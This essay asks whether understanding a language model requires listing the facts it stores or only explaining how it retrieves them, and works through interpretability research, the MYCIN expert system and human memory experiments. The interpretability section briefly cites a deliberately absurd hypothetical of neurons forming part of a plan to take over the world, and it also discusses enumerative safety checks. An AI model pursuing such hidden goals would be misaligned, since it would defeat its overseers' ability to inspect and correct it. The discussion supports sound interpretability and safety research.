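# Does understanding a neural network require listing the facts it stores, or only explaining how it retrieves them?

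## The question, the two views and the terms needed

A large language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple numerical units, that has learned to predict the next word of a text. In training it learns a very large number of particular facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, and general procedures for finding and using them. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain in human terms what such networks do. Its mechanistic branch looks for the explanation in the network's internal numbers and the operations on them. How far an explanation has to go is disputed. People may manage to describe the procedures, but nobody is going to read all the facts, so it matters a good deal whether explaining the procedures is enough to explain the network.

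A program small enough to fit on a postcard has the same two parts. It holds a lookup table, which is a list pairing each input with its output, with no rule connecting the pairs:

| Name | Sport |
|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | basketball |
| Babe Ruth | baseball |

The program also has one rule, which is to find the row whose left cell matches the name in the question and print the right cell. If you type in "Michael Jordan", the program prints "basketball". If you then overwrite that cell with "golf", the same question gets a different answer, although the rule hasn't changed.

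The table is a fact store, the part of a system that holds particular facts. The rule is a retrieval algorithm, the procedure that finds a stored fact and passes it on for use. Someone who has read only the rule knows that the rows don't affect each other and that a misspelt name or a name without a row gets no answer. But she can't tell you what the program will print for Babe Ruth, and the question is whether she still understands the program.

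### Two views and a third possibility

On the algorithms-only view, someone who can explain a network's procedures understands it, even if she hasn't read the facts it stores. The best case for this view is that an explanation has to be shorter than the thing it explains. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, illustrate this with games. Tic-tac-toe can be played in 255,168 ways, yet three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for Go, and whichever few you pick, the ones you left out still matter. Everyday knowledge is more like Go. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and neither fact follows from the other. They suggest dividing such a system into compact principles and incompressible data, and looking for understanding in the principles. After all, anyone with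 a trained network on disk already has a complete description of it, and nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels that this amounts to understanding how it works.

Their principles are the network's design and its learning rules. They doubt that anyone can compactly describe the trained network. The algorithms-only view is based on their division but places it inside the trained network, between the facts stored there and the way the network retrieves them.

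A second argument for the view rests on the difference between memorisation, which is answering from stored cases, and generalisation, which is answering new cases by a rule learned from old ones. A child can recite the times table from memory, but multiplying 37 by 46 takes a method, and that method can be studied. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines the field as the study of the mechanisms behind generalisation. One of its examples is a small network that learned clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Researchers later discovered that the network used Fourier transforms, a technique for breaking signals into waves. There is no such method to discover behind the fact that Babe Ruth played baseball, because no rule connects it to the sport Michael Jordan played. Partly for this reason, a Google DeepMind team recommended leaving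 fact lookup unexplained.

The content view holds that an explanation must include the stored facts, because behaviour depends on them. Suppose the left column of the table lists signal colours and the right column lists what a driverless train does at each. Swapping the two values in the right column would make the train run through red and stop at green. A description of the rule alone would be identical for the safe train and the dangerous one.

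Chalmers (2025) gives the strongest philosophical version of this view in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. We explain people by what they believe and want, and he thinks it is hard to understand an AI system without knowing its goals and how it models the world. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because if *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. We also need to know the system's attitude to a proposition, since it may believe that banks often refuse loans to some group, or may have that as its goal. Chalmers distinguishes algorithmic interpretability, the search for a system's procedures, from representational interpretability, the study of what its internal states represent, and he emphasizes the latter.

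Both sides accept that changing a stored fact changes the network's output. They disagree about whether the fact is part of the system or more like an input to it. A defender of the algorithms-only view can say that we can fully understand a pocket calculator without knowing which numbers its owner will type. Opponents can reply that the owner can see those numbers, whereas a network's facts came out of training, and nobody chose them one by one or checked them afterwards. That reply seems right, but it shows only that the facts are worth checking, not that an explanation of the network has to contain them.

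A middle course, selective reading, is to find the stored facts that bear on a question without listing the rest. Chalmers, who focuses on content, proposes something close to this. His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's beliefs, goals and similar states. He notes that a full log may be impossible, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so the list would never end. He therefore proposes logging only the states active at the time or the most significant ones, or searching for every state that meets some criterion. To check the train, you would look up red and ignore the rest of the table, but somebody has to think of looking up red. A catalogue, an explicit list of everything in the fact store, would not depend on anyone asking the right question, but somebody would have to make it.

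### Four meanings of complete understanding

Part of the disagreement is about the word "complete", which can mean at least four things. The verdict on the toy program depends on which meaning is used.

Understanding a network can mean being able to reproduce every output. By that standard, a copy of the program is a perfect explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls the full trace of a network's computation on an input a "straightforward explanation". Every network has such a trace, and it is accurate, precise and falsifiable, but not compact or useful. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) makes the more general point that complete knowledge of the low-level parts leaves the behavior of the whole opaque. Reproducing every output requires all the facts the network stores, but nobody has to read them.

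Understanding can also mean being able to predict behavior on new inputs. Sharkey and colleagues define it similarly, as using knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. In this sense, whether you need the stored facts depends on the input. The rule is enough to predict what happens when a name is missing, but predicting the output for a name that is there requires the table. Language models mix the two. A model relies mostly on a method to handle a sum it has never seen, mostly on stored facts to answer a question about the mayor of a small town, and on both in much of ordinary conversation.

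A person may instead want to know how the network produces its outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires its steps to match those inside the model. Two programs could print the same sports while one searches the table from the top and the other calculates a row number from the letters of the name. You can't find out which program you have by reading the table's cells. The algorithms-only view is right about this sense of understanding.

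Last, "complete" can mean understanding a network well enough to rule out dangerous behavior. That is a claim about every input, including those nobody has tried. Knowing the retrieval rule doesn't help establish it, because a rule that can fetch a harmless recipe can also fetch a harmful one. Sharkey and colleagues describe an idea called enumerative safety. If researchers could identify all of a network's components, even a rough description of each might let them see that none relates to bioweapons, and so predict that the model probably can't teach anyone to make one. This idea is largely why researchers hope to list every feature in a model. For dangers that depend on what the network stores, the content view is right and the algorithms-only view has little to offer. Sharkey and colleagues add that near-term methods may be able to support narrower claims about one specific bad behavior,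 and selective reading has its best chance with these claims.

The two views need not contradict each other. Leaving most of the facts unread doesn't hinder a scientist who is asking how a model recalls them, but it does prevent an inspector from certifying that the model will never give out a certain recipe.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass a text through a stack of layers as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training sets the network's weights, which are numbers that then stay fixed. The network uses them to compute other numbers, called activations, afresh for each text. Chalmers compares weights and activations to an old philosophical distinction between standing beliefs and current judgments. You have a standing belief that Paris is the capital of France even while you are asleep. A belief like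 that would be stored in a network's weights, while a judgment you are making now would correspond to activations. So to the extent that a transformer has a fact store, it is in the weights.

Each token has its own running set of activations, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, compares the residual stream to a bank of sliders, one for each property, which the layers push up or down. Attention is the part of a layer that carries information from one token's position to another's. The other part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, is a block of neurons that processes each position separately. Many researchers think MLP layers store most of the facts. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) surveys work in which experimenters have found knowledge stored in these layers as keys and values, rather like the two columns of the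 toy table, and have edited individual facts by changing the layers' weights.

A slider in Beckmann's comparison is a feature: a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction among its activations. A direction is a fixed mixture of neurons, say a lot of one and a little of another, and the more the activations resemble it, the more strongly the property is present. A circuit is a group of connected network parts that computes some features from others. Reverse-engineering a network means working back from its weights to a description of what it computes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) set a high standard by asking for a complete specification, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode, which is a sketch of a program written partly in ordinary English. In practice, researchers take the network apart, guess what each part does,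 and test the guess.

A network is hard to take apart because a single neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, disputed this. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives his best-known example, a neuron that fires for both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. He thinks it detects pointed shapes. In a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an early language model, he now finds one main meaning in about 70%. In 2023 he had managed to interpret 1.7% of that model's neurons. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes an estimate of about 90% for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, but warns against comparing the 1.7% and 90% figures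 directly.

Cammarata suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts one cares about, because each part explained narrows down what its neighbours could mean, as in a crossword. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is less hopeful. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A catalogue of what each neuron means on its own would leave out what such combinations do.

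### How a transformer answers a factual prompt

In Beckmann's idealised account of how a model completes the prompt "Michael Jordan plays", attention first copies the *Michael* feature to the position of "Jordan". An MLP layer there combines the two names into one feature for the person, whose outgoing weights switch on others, such as *plays basketball* and *Chicago Bulls player*. Attention then carries this information to the last token, where the model predicts "basketball". *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a similar sequence as the accepted picture, but adds that several mechanisms sum their contributions. An experiment in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) supports the middle step. The researchers replaced activations at the subject's position with ones from early layers, so that later stages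 received the name before the network had filled in the facts. This reduced the rate at which attention extracted the right attribute by up to half.

All this makes a transformer sound like the postcard program. It differs in one awkward respect, which is that the table and the rule don't sit in separate places. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) stresses that a neural network, unlike a conventional symbolic program, consults no rules in a database while it works; the weights settle how it processes an input. Beckmann shows the difficulty in a line of algebra. At each step a layer multiplies its input features $x_i$ by weights $w_{ik}$ to get its output features:

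$$y_k = \sum_i x_i w_{ik}$$

Fix an output $k$, and the weights give a recipe for detecting something, a mixture of inputs that switches $k$ on. Fix an input $i$ instead, and the weights $w_{ik}$ are a row of stored associations, everything that *Michael Jordan* calls up. It is the same sum either way. Beckmann proposes to tell the cases apart by asking how far one input dominates:

$$CR_k = \frac{\max_i |w_{ik}|}{\sum_i |w_{ik}|}$$

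Weights of 9, 0.5 and 0.5 give a ratio of 0.9, which suggests that the layer is retrieving a stored fact. Three equal weights give 0.33, which suggests that it is combining its inputs into something new. This is so far only a proposal, and it requires finding the features first, because the ratio means little for raw neurons.

A single fact can also involve several places in the network. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied two open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They looked for a minimal set of layers that must process the name for the model to still answer "German", and filled the layers in between with activations from a prompt about Bill Gates. For most facts the set contained more than one layer, often with gaps between them.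 They also found at least one other set for most facts, longer and deeper in the network, that worked in its place. Overwriting a cell on a postcard without changing the rule is easy, but these models can reach the same fact by more than one route, so an edit that blocks one route may leave another open.

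## MYCIN: a program and its rule base

MYCIN was an expert system, a program meant to give specialist advice in a narrow field. Computer scientists and physicians at Stanford University built it in the 1970s to advise doctors on which drugs to give for bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* divides such a system into a knowledge base, which holds facts and associations about the subject, and an inference engine, which draws conclusions from them. These correspond to the table and rule in the postcard program, except that the inference engine can combine entries to reach conclusions nobody typed in. People wrote both parts in a readable form, so we can use MYCIN to try out the two views of explanation without first extracting the facts from a network.

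### The rules and the interpreter

MYCIN stored most of its medical knowledge as if-then rules, about 200 at first and almost 500 by 1978. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives Rule 036 as an example. If an organism is Gram-negative (the result of a staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (unable to grow in oxygen), there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number that runs from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

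The engine, or rule interpreter, worked by backward chaining, starting from a question and working back to the data that would answer it. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* shows it as two small flow charts. A procedure called MONITOR goes through a rule's conditions in order. When a condition depends on a value the program doesn't have, MONITOR calls a second procedure, FINDOUT, which collects every rule that could supply the value and passes each one to MONITOR. Those rules have conditions of their own, so the two procedures keep calling each other until they reach something only the doctor can supply. FINDOUT tries the rules first for anything that takes judgement, but for laboratory results it prompts the doctor first and tries the rules if the doctor doesn't know.

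Van Melle's sample patient is Fred Braun, a 55-year-old man with bacteria growing in a blood sample. Simplified, and with one answer made up, part of his consultation goes like this:

1. The interpreter starts with Rule 092, which recommends a therapy if some organism requires one. To find out whether one does, it tries Rule 090, which needs to know whether the organism is causing significant disease and what the organism is.
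2. Several rules bear on significance. Under Rule 038, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant. No rule can infer where the sample came from, so the program asks. The doctor types "BLOD", the program corrects the spelling, and blood is on its list of sterile sites.
3. The organism's identity is a laboratory result, so the program asks for it. The doctor answers that it is unknown.
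4. The interpreter now collects the rules that draw conclusions about identity. Rule 036 is one of them, and it needs the Gram stain (negative, the doctor answers), the shape (a rod) and whether the organism is anaerobic.
5. Suppose the doctor is sure that it is. All three conditions hold, and the interpreter records *Bacteroides* with a certainty of 0.6. It then goes on to the other identity rules, because it doesn't stop at the first one that succeeds.

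Doctors are often less sure than this. MYCIN treats a set of conditions as only as certain as the least certain of them, and scales the rule's own strength down by that amount. In Shortliffe's example, a rule of strength 0.8 has three conditions with certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, which gives

$$0.8 \times \min(1.0,\ 0.8,\ 0.6) = 0.48$$

In the full consultation MYCIN listed four likely identities, *E. coli* among them, and recommended gentamicin, a single drug that covered all four.

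The two flow charts are not much help in understanding why MYCIN recommended gentamicin. They show why the program asked about the blood sample before the Gram stain, but they contain nothing about blood, stains or drugs. The designers seem to have seen this, because they built explanations out of rules. A doctor who typed WHY in reply to a question got the rule the interpreter was working on, and typing WHY again showed the rule that had called for that one. So the medical content of the explanation came from the knowledge base, and the interpreter supplied the order.

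### The same interpreter with other rules

MYCIN's designers believed they had kept the medical knowledge separate from the reasoning. In 1974 Bill van Melle tested this by replacing the rules about infections with rules about car horns. According to *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine*, he took fifteen rules from a Pontiac service manual. One of them recommends replacing the relay if the horn is dead, the relay clicks, and a test lamp connected in a certain way stays dark. The interpreter could handle the new rules, but the exercise revealed a few places where the code was specific to medicine because programmers had written "organism" when they meant "cause".

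With its medical rules removed, MYCIN became EMYCIN, short for Essential MYCIN, and people added rules about other subjects. Bennett and Engelmore's *Experience Using EMYCIN* describes SACON, which has 170 rules about structural engineering. In a sample consultation about the wing of a Boeing 747, SACON asks for the material, the dimensions and the number of times the load will be applied. It then recommends a type of computer simulation and advises the engineer to check for metal fatigue. SACON and MYCIN share an interpreter, so someone who understands it knows that both programs ask questions only when a rule calls for the answer. They would still have to read the rules to learn that MYCIN gives advice on blood infections and SACON on structural engineering.

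The designers also considered keeping the rules and changing how the program reasoned with them. *Major Lessons from This Work* points out that MYCIN could have gone down its list of 120 organisms, asking for the evidence for and against each one. The conversation would have been tedious, but the diagnoses would have been the same. More generally, the designers concluded that reasoning forward from the data would have performed as well as backward chaining. The choice of algorithm therefore mattered less to MYCIN's conclusions than the content of the rules. It had more effect on the order of the questions, which a doctor using the program would notice.

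Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, had already generalized from this kind of experience. He argued that a program's problem-solving power comes mainly from its specialist knowledge, and only very secondarily from the generality or power of its inference method, so programs must be "knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor". His newest example was PUFF, which diagnosed lung disorders. His colleagues built it by removing the infection rules from a version of MYCIN and adding 55 rules obtained from a lung specialist in less than 50 hours of the specialist's time. None of these rules were in any textbook. On 150 new cases, PUFF's diagnoses agreed with an expert's roughly 90 to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match counted as agreement.

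Feigenbaum's principle is about what makes a program good at its job, so a defender of the algorithms-only view could accept it and still say that the interpreter explains how every EMYCIN system reaches its conclusions, while the rules only explain why this one is useful to lung doctors. That reply assumes that the method for reaching conclusions is in the interpreter, but in 1983 it turned out that a good part of the method was in the rules.

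### Strategy in the order of the conditions

In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey considers the problem from a teacher's perspective. He had built a program called GUIDON to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, assuming that each rule was a separate piece of medical knowledge. GUIDON could show students the rules but couldn't explain the approach behind them, because nobody had written it down.

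His best example is Rule 535, the alcoholic rule. It finds some evidence for two particular bacteria if the following conditions hold:

- the infection is meningitis
- the evidence is only circumstantial
- the meningitis is bacterial
- the patient is over 17
- the patient is an alcoholic

The rule's medical content is the link between alcoholism and the bacteria. The age condition is there to stop the program from asking whether a child drinks. MYCIN contains no statement that children are rarely alcoholics. The rule's author put the age condition before the one about alcoholism and relied on the interpreter to check them in order. Swapping these last two conditions would not change the rule's conclusion about any patient, since "A and B" means the same as "B and A" in logic, but the program would start asking whether young children drink.

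The conditions about meningitis also make the program establish that the infection is meningitis, and then that it is bacterial, before considering which bacteria to treat. Clancey followed this pattern through the whole rule set and found a plan of diagnosis that starts with whether there is an infection and narrows down to particular bacteria. He thought the plan was worth teaching to students, though it was not a complete model of how physicians think. The plan shows only when someone looks at many rules together and notices, for example, that dozens of them begin with the same few conditions. No single rule contains it, and neither does the interpreter, which works the same way for car horns.

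Some of the order is accidental. The interpreter tries the rules for a given question in numerical order, and the numbers reflect when people typed the rules in. MYCIN asks about alcoholism before steroids because Rule 535 comes before Rule 543. A reader with the complete list can't tell this accident from the deliberate placing of the age condition, since both appear only as sequence. Clancey needed many hours with the people who wrote the rules to work out what they had meant. Clancey and Letsinger's *NEOMYCIN* describes the reorganised system that resulted, which keeps the diagnostic strategy in separate rules that mention no particular disease. One of them, for example, tells the program to consider the common causes of a disease before the unusual ones.

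This is awkward for the algorithms-only view, because an account of MYCIN that covered only the interpreter would miss how the program narrows down from infection to bacterium, which most people would call a procedure. The content view has a problem too, because someone could read every rule and still not understand them. One rule bars tetracycline for children under eight because the drug settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but that reason was never in the program, so no list of what MYCIN stored would include it. We can predict what MYCIN will prescribe without knowing the reason, but a doctor needs it to see that the rule should give way when a child might die of the infection.

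### Where the program ends and the data begin

One could draw the line between algorithm and data in several places in MYCIN, so moving the hidden strategy to the algorithm's side may not keep the division clean. MYCIN's designers wrote it in LISP, a programming language that treats programs and data alike, and each rule is both an entry the interpreter can look up and a piece of LISP that the computer can run.

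Some rules have data of their own. MYCIN has a table listing the Gram stain, shape and oxygen needs of every type of bacterium it covers. Rule 030 looks up a known organism in the table and copies its properties. Without the table, the designers would have needed several separate rules, one for streptococcus and so on. They could therefore store the same information about streptococcus as a rule or as a row in a table. What counts as data depends on which interpreter one starts from:

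| Starting point | What it treats as data |
|---|---|
| LISP | All of MYCIN, including the backward-chaining interpreter |
| The backward-chaining interpreter | The rules and the tables |
| Rule 030 | The table of bacterial properties |

Explaining the algorithm without reading the data could mean two things, depending on which part of MYCIN counts as the interpreter. If it is the backward chainer, the explanation takes two flow charts and leaves out all the medicine. If it is the rules, such as Rule 030, the explanation includes nearly 500 pieces of medical knowledge, and the algorithms-only view becomes hard to distinguish from the view that understanding requires listing the stored facts.

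EMYCIN gives a practical reason to draw the line between the interpreter and the rules, since people could replace all the rules and leave the interpreter almost unchanged. But this doesn't show that the rules contain only facts, because when van Melle removed the infection rules, he also removed the strategy for diagnosing infections.

### A network's weights as a compiled program

The same question is harder to answer for a neural network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah compares neural networks to computer programs. He likens a network's parameters, mainly its weights, to a program binary, the file of machine code that a computer runs and that people find very hard to read. The network's architecture corresponds to the processor or interpreter that runs the binary, its activations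 to the program's memory while it runs, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable.

In this comparison the architecture is the interpreter and the weights are the binary, so the binary contains everything the network learned, including both the facts and the procedures for finding them. An untrained transformer, unlike EMYCIN, doesn't come with a working method of reasoning. The algorithms-only view therefore requires separating procedures from facts within the weights, and nobody designed the weights to have that separation.

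An ordinary binary holds both instructions and constants, such as the tax rates in a payroll program. If facts in a network are like those rates, the postcard example applies again, and we can explain how the network finds them without reading most of them. Olah's comparison doesn't treat constants separately, so we can't use it to decide whether they belong in the explanation.

His account of understanding does suggest that an explanation should include the facts. He argues that a line of code such as `y = x + 5` means nothing until one knows what *x* and *y* stand for, and that we can likewise understand a parameter only if we understand the activations it connects. Suppose a large weight connects a *Michael Jordan* feature to a *plays basketball* feature. Anyone who knows what both features mean and sees that the weight is large already knows the stored fact. By this standard, a full explanation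 of the weight has to include that fact.

A few such weights are enough if the rest are ordinary entries that work the same way, as a defender of the algorithms-only view would argue. In MYCIN, not all of them were ordinary. The age condition in Rule 535 looked like one more medical detail but controlled the questioning, and someone who sampled a dozen other rules would have missed it.

Olah argues for reverse engineering because a network has far too many possible inputs to check one by one, whereas its parameters, however numerous, are a finite description of what it does with all of them. People have managed to understand large compiled programs such as operating systems, and he expects networks to be at least as hard. Lillicrap and Kording wanted an explanation shorter than the thing it explains, which Olah doesn't promise.

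The comparison also makes a network seem easier to interpret than it is. Compiled programs commonly keep large tables in a section of the file separate from the instructions. A standard transformer has no such section, though designers can add a separate table for stored patterns, as in the model Engram.

### Knowledge without a knowledge base

A network with no knowledge base may not store facts at all. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* addresses this doubt with a distinction from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores the rule and retrieves it when needed, so that a programmer with access could in principle read it off. MYCIN's rules fit this description. At the other extreme, a system may merely conform to a rule, meaning only that its answers fit the rule. A network that tells cats from dogs might conform to both "pointy ears mean cat"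 and "slit pupils mean cat", and its answers alone may not reveal which rule it uses, if either.

Tacit knowledge is an intermediate case, in which the system has no written rule, but some structure inside it does what the rule describes and causes the behavior. Davies set conditions for tacit knowledge. One is, roughly, that the same internal mechanism must be responsible for all the cases a rule covers. He didn't think neural networks met these conditions. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* argues that large language models can, and uses "rule" broadly enough to include single facts.

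Its evidence comes from experiments that edit a model's weights. In one, researchers changed the stored location of the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Berlin. The model then named Berlin when asked where the tower was, and it also described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. Nobody had edited that second answer, so the change seems to have affected something that several answers depend on, as one would expect if the model stored a fact rather than a list of separate replies. The paper calls such evidence preliminary, and Hochman and colleagues found redundant routes, which make it less clear that a single mechanism produces all the answers.

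If the argument is right, a network does store facts that affect what it does, but treating them as an unread database understates the work of reading them. With MYCIN, you could set the rule file aside and look up the rule you wanted later. Finding the facts a network holds tacitly would take interpretive work, just as finding its algorithms does, so leaving them for later would postpone part of the research.

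By the same definition, MYCIN had tacit knowledge. Its consultations were shaped by a plan of narrowing down from infection to bacterium, but no line of the program stated that plan. Clancey had to reconstruct it from the rules, even though anyone could read them in English.

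## Human semantic memory: how recall works and what a person knows

Nobody can print out a person's memory and read it, as Clancey could with MYCIN's rules. But psychologists have found regularities in how people recall facts, and they didn't need to list what anyone knew to do so. If explaining how a system retrieves facts is ever enough to understand it, it should be enough for human memory.

Most of this research concerns semantic memory, a person's general knowledge. In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving contrasted it with episodic memory, which covers the events of one's own life and when and where they happened. Shanahan, in a University of Stirling thesis, notes that people say they *know* canaries are yellow, and that it would sound odd to say they *remember* it. Tulving also included rules and algorithms for handling symbols and concepts in semantic memory, so long division presumably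 belongs there too. Experiments on recall mostly don't study these rules and algorithms. According to Rogers, theorists in the 1960s and early 1970s assumed a vast set of stored propositions and some process that retrieves them, like the postcard program on a larger scale.

### Timing the search

The best-known of these theories began as a computer program. Ross Quillian wanted to give a machine enough knowledge to understand a newspaper or a textbook, and he saved space by storing each fact once, at the most general level where it was true. According to Baylor University's *Lab 8. Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions*, a manual for psychology students, the psychologist Allan Collins suspected that human memory might be organized the same way.

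In the model they developed together, *shark* links to *fish*, and *fish* links to *animal*. The fact that animals eat is stored only at *animal*. To judge the sentence "A shark can eat", you start at *shark*, find nothing about eating, and move up to *fish*, then to *animal*. Judging "A shark can swim" takes one move, because swimming is stored at *fish*, and "A shark can bite" takes none, because biting is stored at *shark*. Exceptions are stored with the concept they concern, so you find the fact that ostriches can't fly at *ostrich*, before you reach *bird*.

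In experiments published in 1969, Collins and Quillian timed how long people took to press a button marking short sentences true or false. Each extra level of the category hierarchy added about 75 milliseconds. According to the Baylor University manual, they measured speed because they were interested in the structure of semantic memory, not its content. This seems to fit the algorithms-only view, since the same 75 milliseconds per level should apply to sharks, canaries and everything else, and you can state the law without knowing what else a person believes about sharks.

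The model covered only true sentences, though. Someone can reject "A shark plays basketball" because sharks have no arms or because the ocean has no basketball courts. Collins and Quillian concluded that nobody could predict exactly how people would reject a given false sentence.

Some true sentences also caused trouble for the hierarchy model. Langston gives the usual example in *Cognitive Psychology, Notes 8*. People confirm "A robin is a bird" faster than "A chicken is a bird", although both are one link away from *bird*. Robins are more typical birds, but the number of links doesn't reflect that. A rival theory, feature comparison, does account for typicality. It supposes that each concept has a set of features, and that people decide whether a robin is a bird by checking how well the two sets match. Response times should therefore depend on similarity, not on distance in a hierarchy.

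Feature comparison has fared better overall, but it also leaves some results unexplained. The dispute dragged on partly because the experimenters could not control what their subjects already knew. Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic (2012), in *Semantic Memory Redux*, give the example of killer whales. Two people may both press "true" when asked whether killer whales breathe air, but one may have stored the fact through long experience of them, while the other has to infer it from their being mammals.

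Murphy and colleagues therefore taught people categories that don't exist. In one experiment, 22 students memorised 16 sentences such as "All PIMs are BOTs" and "All BOTs are RELs", and then judged those sentences along with others that followed from them, such as "All PIMs are RELs". The results fit Collins and Quillian's model well:

| Links between the two names | Mean time to answer "true" | Accuracy |
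|---|---|---|
| 1 (memorised) | 3.3 s | 87% |
| 2 | 5.3 s | 67% |
| 3 | 6.9 s | 69% |

In two earlier experiments in the series, which used the same names, hierarchy and test, the pattern was reversed, and students tended to answer fastest when the two names were furthest apart. One group had learned the names as kinds of invented bug, and the other had studied a diagram of the whole hierarchy. Murphy and colleagues suggest that the first group compared features, which was easy for the broadest categories because they had only one feature to check (every SUP, for instance, was rounded). The second group may have remembered which side of the diagram each name was on. Murphy and colleagues conclude that people can store a bare hierarchy and reason their way up it, but that this is slow and people avoid it when they can.

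So the students' retrieval algorithm depended on what they had stored. Students who had stored only links climbed them, while those who had stored anything richer found a shortcut. A defender of the algorithms-only view could fairly reply that a list of the possible procedures, with the conditions for each, is still a general explanation that leaves out the facts. But to apply that list to a particular person, you would have to find out which condition she was in, which depends on what she knows.

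### The fan effect

John Anderson also preferred invented facts. *Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory* (Anderson, 1983) explains that real ones have too many properties that an experimenter can't control. In the first experiment of his series, subjects memorised 26 sentences such as "A doctor is in the bank" and "A lawyer is in the park". Each person and each place appeared in one, two or three sentences. Once the subjects could recall everything perfectly, they saw sentences on a screen and pressed a button to say whether they had studied them. The false sentences recombined people and places from the studied ones.

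People took 1.17 seconds on average to recognise a sentence if its place appeared in only one sentence, 1.20 if it appeared in two and 1.25 if it appeared in three. When both the person and the place appeared in three, they took 1.36 seconds. Anderson calls the number of facts attached to a concept its fan, and this slowing is called the fan effect.

His explanation is that reading "The lawyer is in the park" activates the concepts *lawyer* and *park*, and activation then spreads from each along its links. You recognise the sentence when enough activation from the two meets. Each concept has a limited amount to send out, so the more links it has, the less goes down each of them. The links don't have to get equal amounts. If $s_i$ is the strength of link $i$, which grows with study, its share is

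$$\text{share}_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

Suppose subjects study two facts about a lawyer three times each. They also study four facts about a farmer, one of them three times and the others once each. Each lawyer fact gets 3/6 of the activation from its concept, and so does the farmer fact studied three times. Anderson found that subjects recognised such facts about equally fast, even though one concept had twice as many facts as the other.

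In this theory, people reject a false sentence by waiting for the activation to meet and giving up when it doesn't. Glucksberg and McCloskey found that subjects who had learned nothing about whether John had a rifle were quick to say they didn't know. Subjects who had memorised the sentence "It is not known whether John has the rifle" took longer, because they had a stored fact to find and evaluate.

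The sentences in these experiments were about fictional lawyers, and a subject who decides whether she studied a sentence earlier is arguably using what Tulving called episodic memory, not semantic memory. *Interference with Real World Knowledge* (Lewis and Anderson, 1976) tested whether the effect extends to things people really know. In the first experiment, women read up to four invented facts about each of 20 famous people, for example that George Washington wrote *Tom Sawyer* or that Napoleon was from India. They then judged whether various sentences were true, counting the invented facts as true. The more invented facts a woman had read about Washington, the longer she took to confirm that he crossed the Delaware. According to *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, Tulving argued from 1972 onward that episodic and semantic memory depend on each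 other, so the result need not count against his distinction.

People sometimes retrieve a fact faster when they know more about its subject, although the fan effect, taken literally, implies that experts should be the slowest. Anderson found that subjects took 2.16 seconds to confirm that Ted Kennedy was a senator and 2.50 seconds for Birch Bayh, a less famous senator. Practice seems to be part of the explanation. Anderson had subjects go through the same sentences five days a week for five weeks, until they had seen each one 600 times. Times for high-fan and low-fan sentences fell towards the same limit of 0.36 seconds, so with enough practice the difference would disappear.

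The other part of the answer depends on the content of the facts. In an experiment by Smith, Adams and Schorr, subjects learned that Marty produced the sour note and that he realised his seam was split. Learning a third fact, that Marty painted the old barn, slowed them down. Learning instead that he played the damaged bagpipes did not, presumably because the bagpipes explain the other two facts. The number of facts is the same in both cases, so a law based on that number would predict the same result for both.

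Anderson's explanation is that when facts belong together, people can judge whether a sentence fits the story instead of searching memory for the sentence itself. He and Lynne Reder tested this with stories such as a doctor's train journey. When the false test sentences were about something else, like putting soap in a washer, extra facts about the journey did not slow recognition. When the false sentences were also about trains, people could no longer identify the true ones by whether they fit the story, and the fan effect returned.

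### What the researcher has to supply

These experiments established general laws without a catalogue of everything in anyone's mind, but the researchers still had to account for what their subjects knew. Anderson wrote all 26 sentences in his fact store, so he had a complete catalogue within the experiment. Lewis and Anderson did not know what else their subjects knew about Napoleon, so they assigned the invented facts at random and relied on averages.

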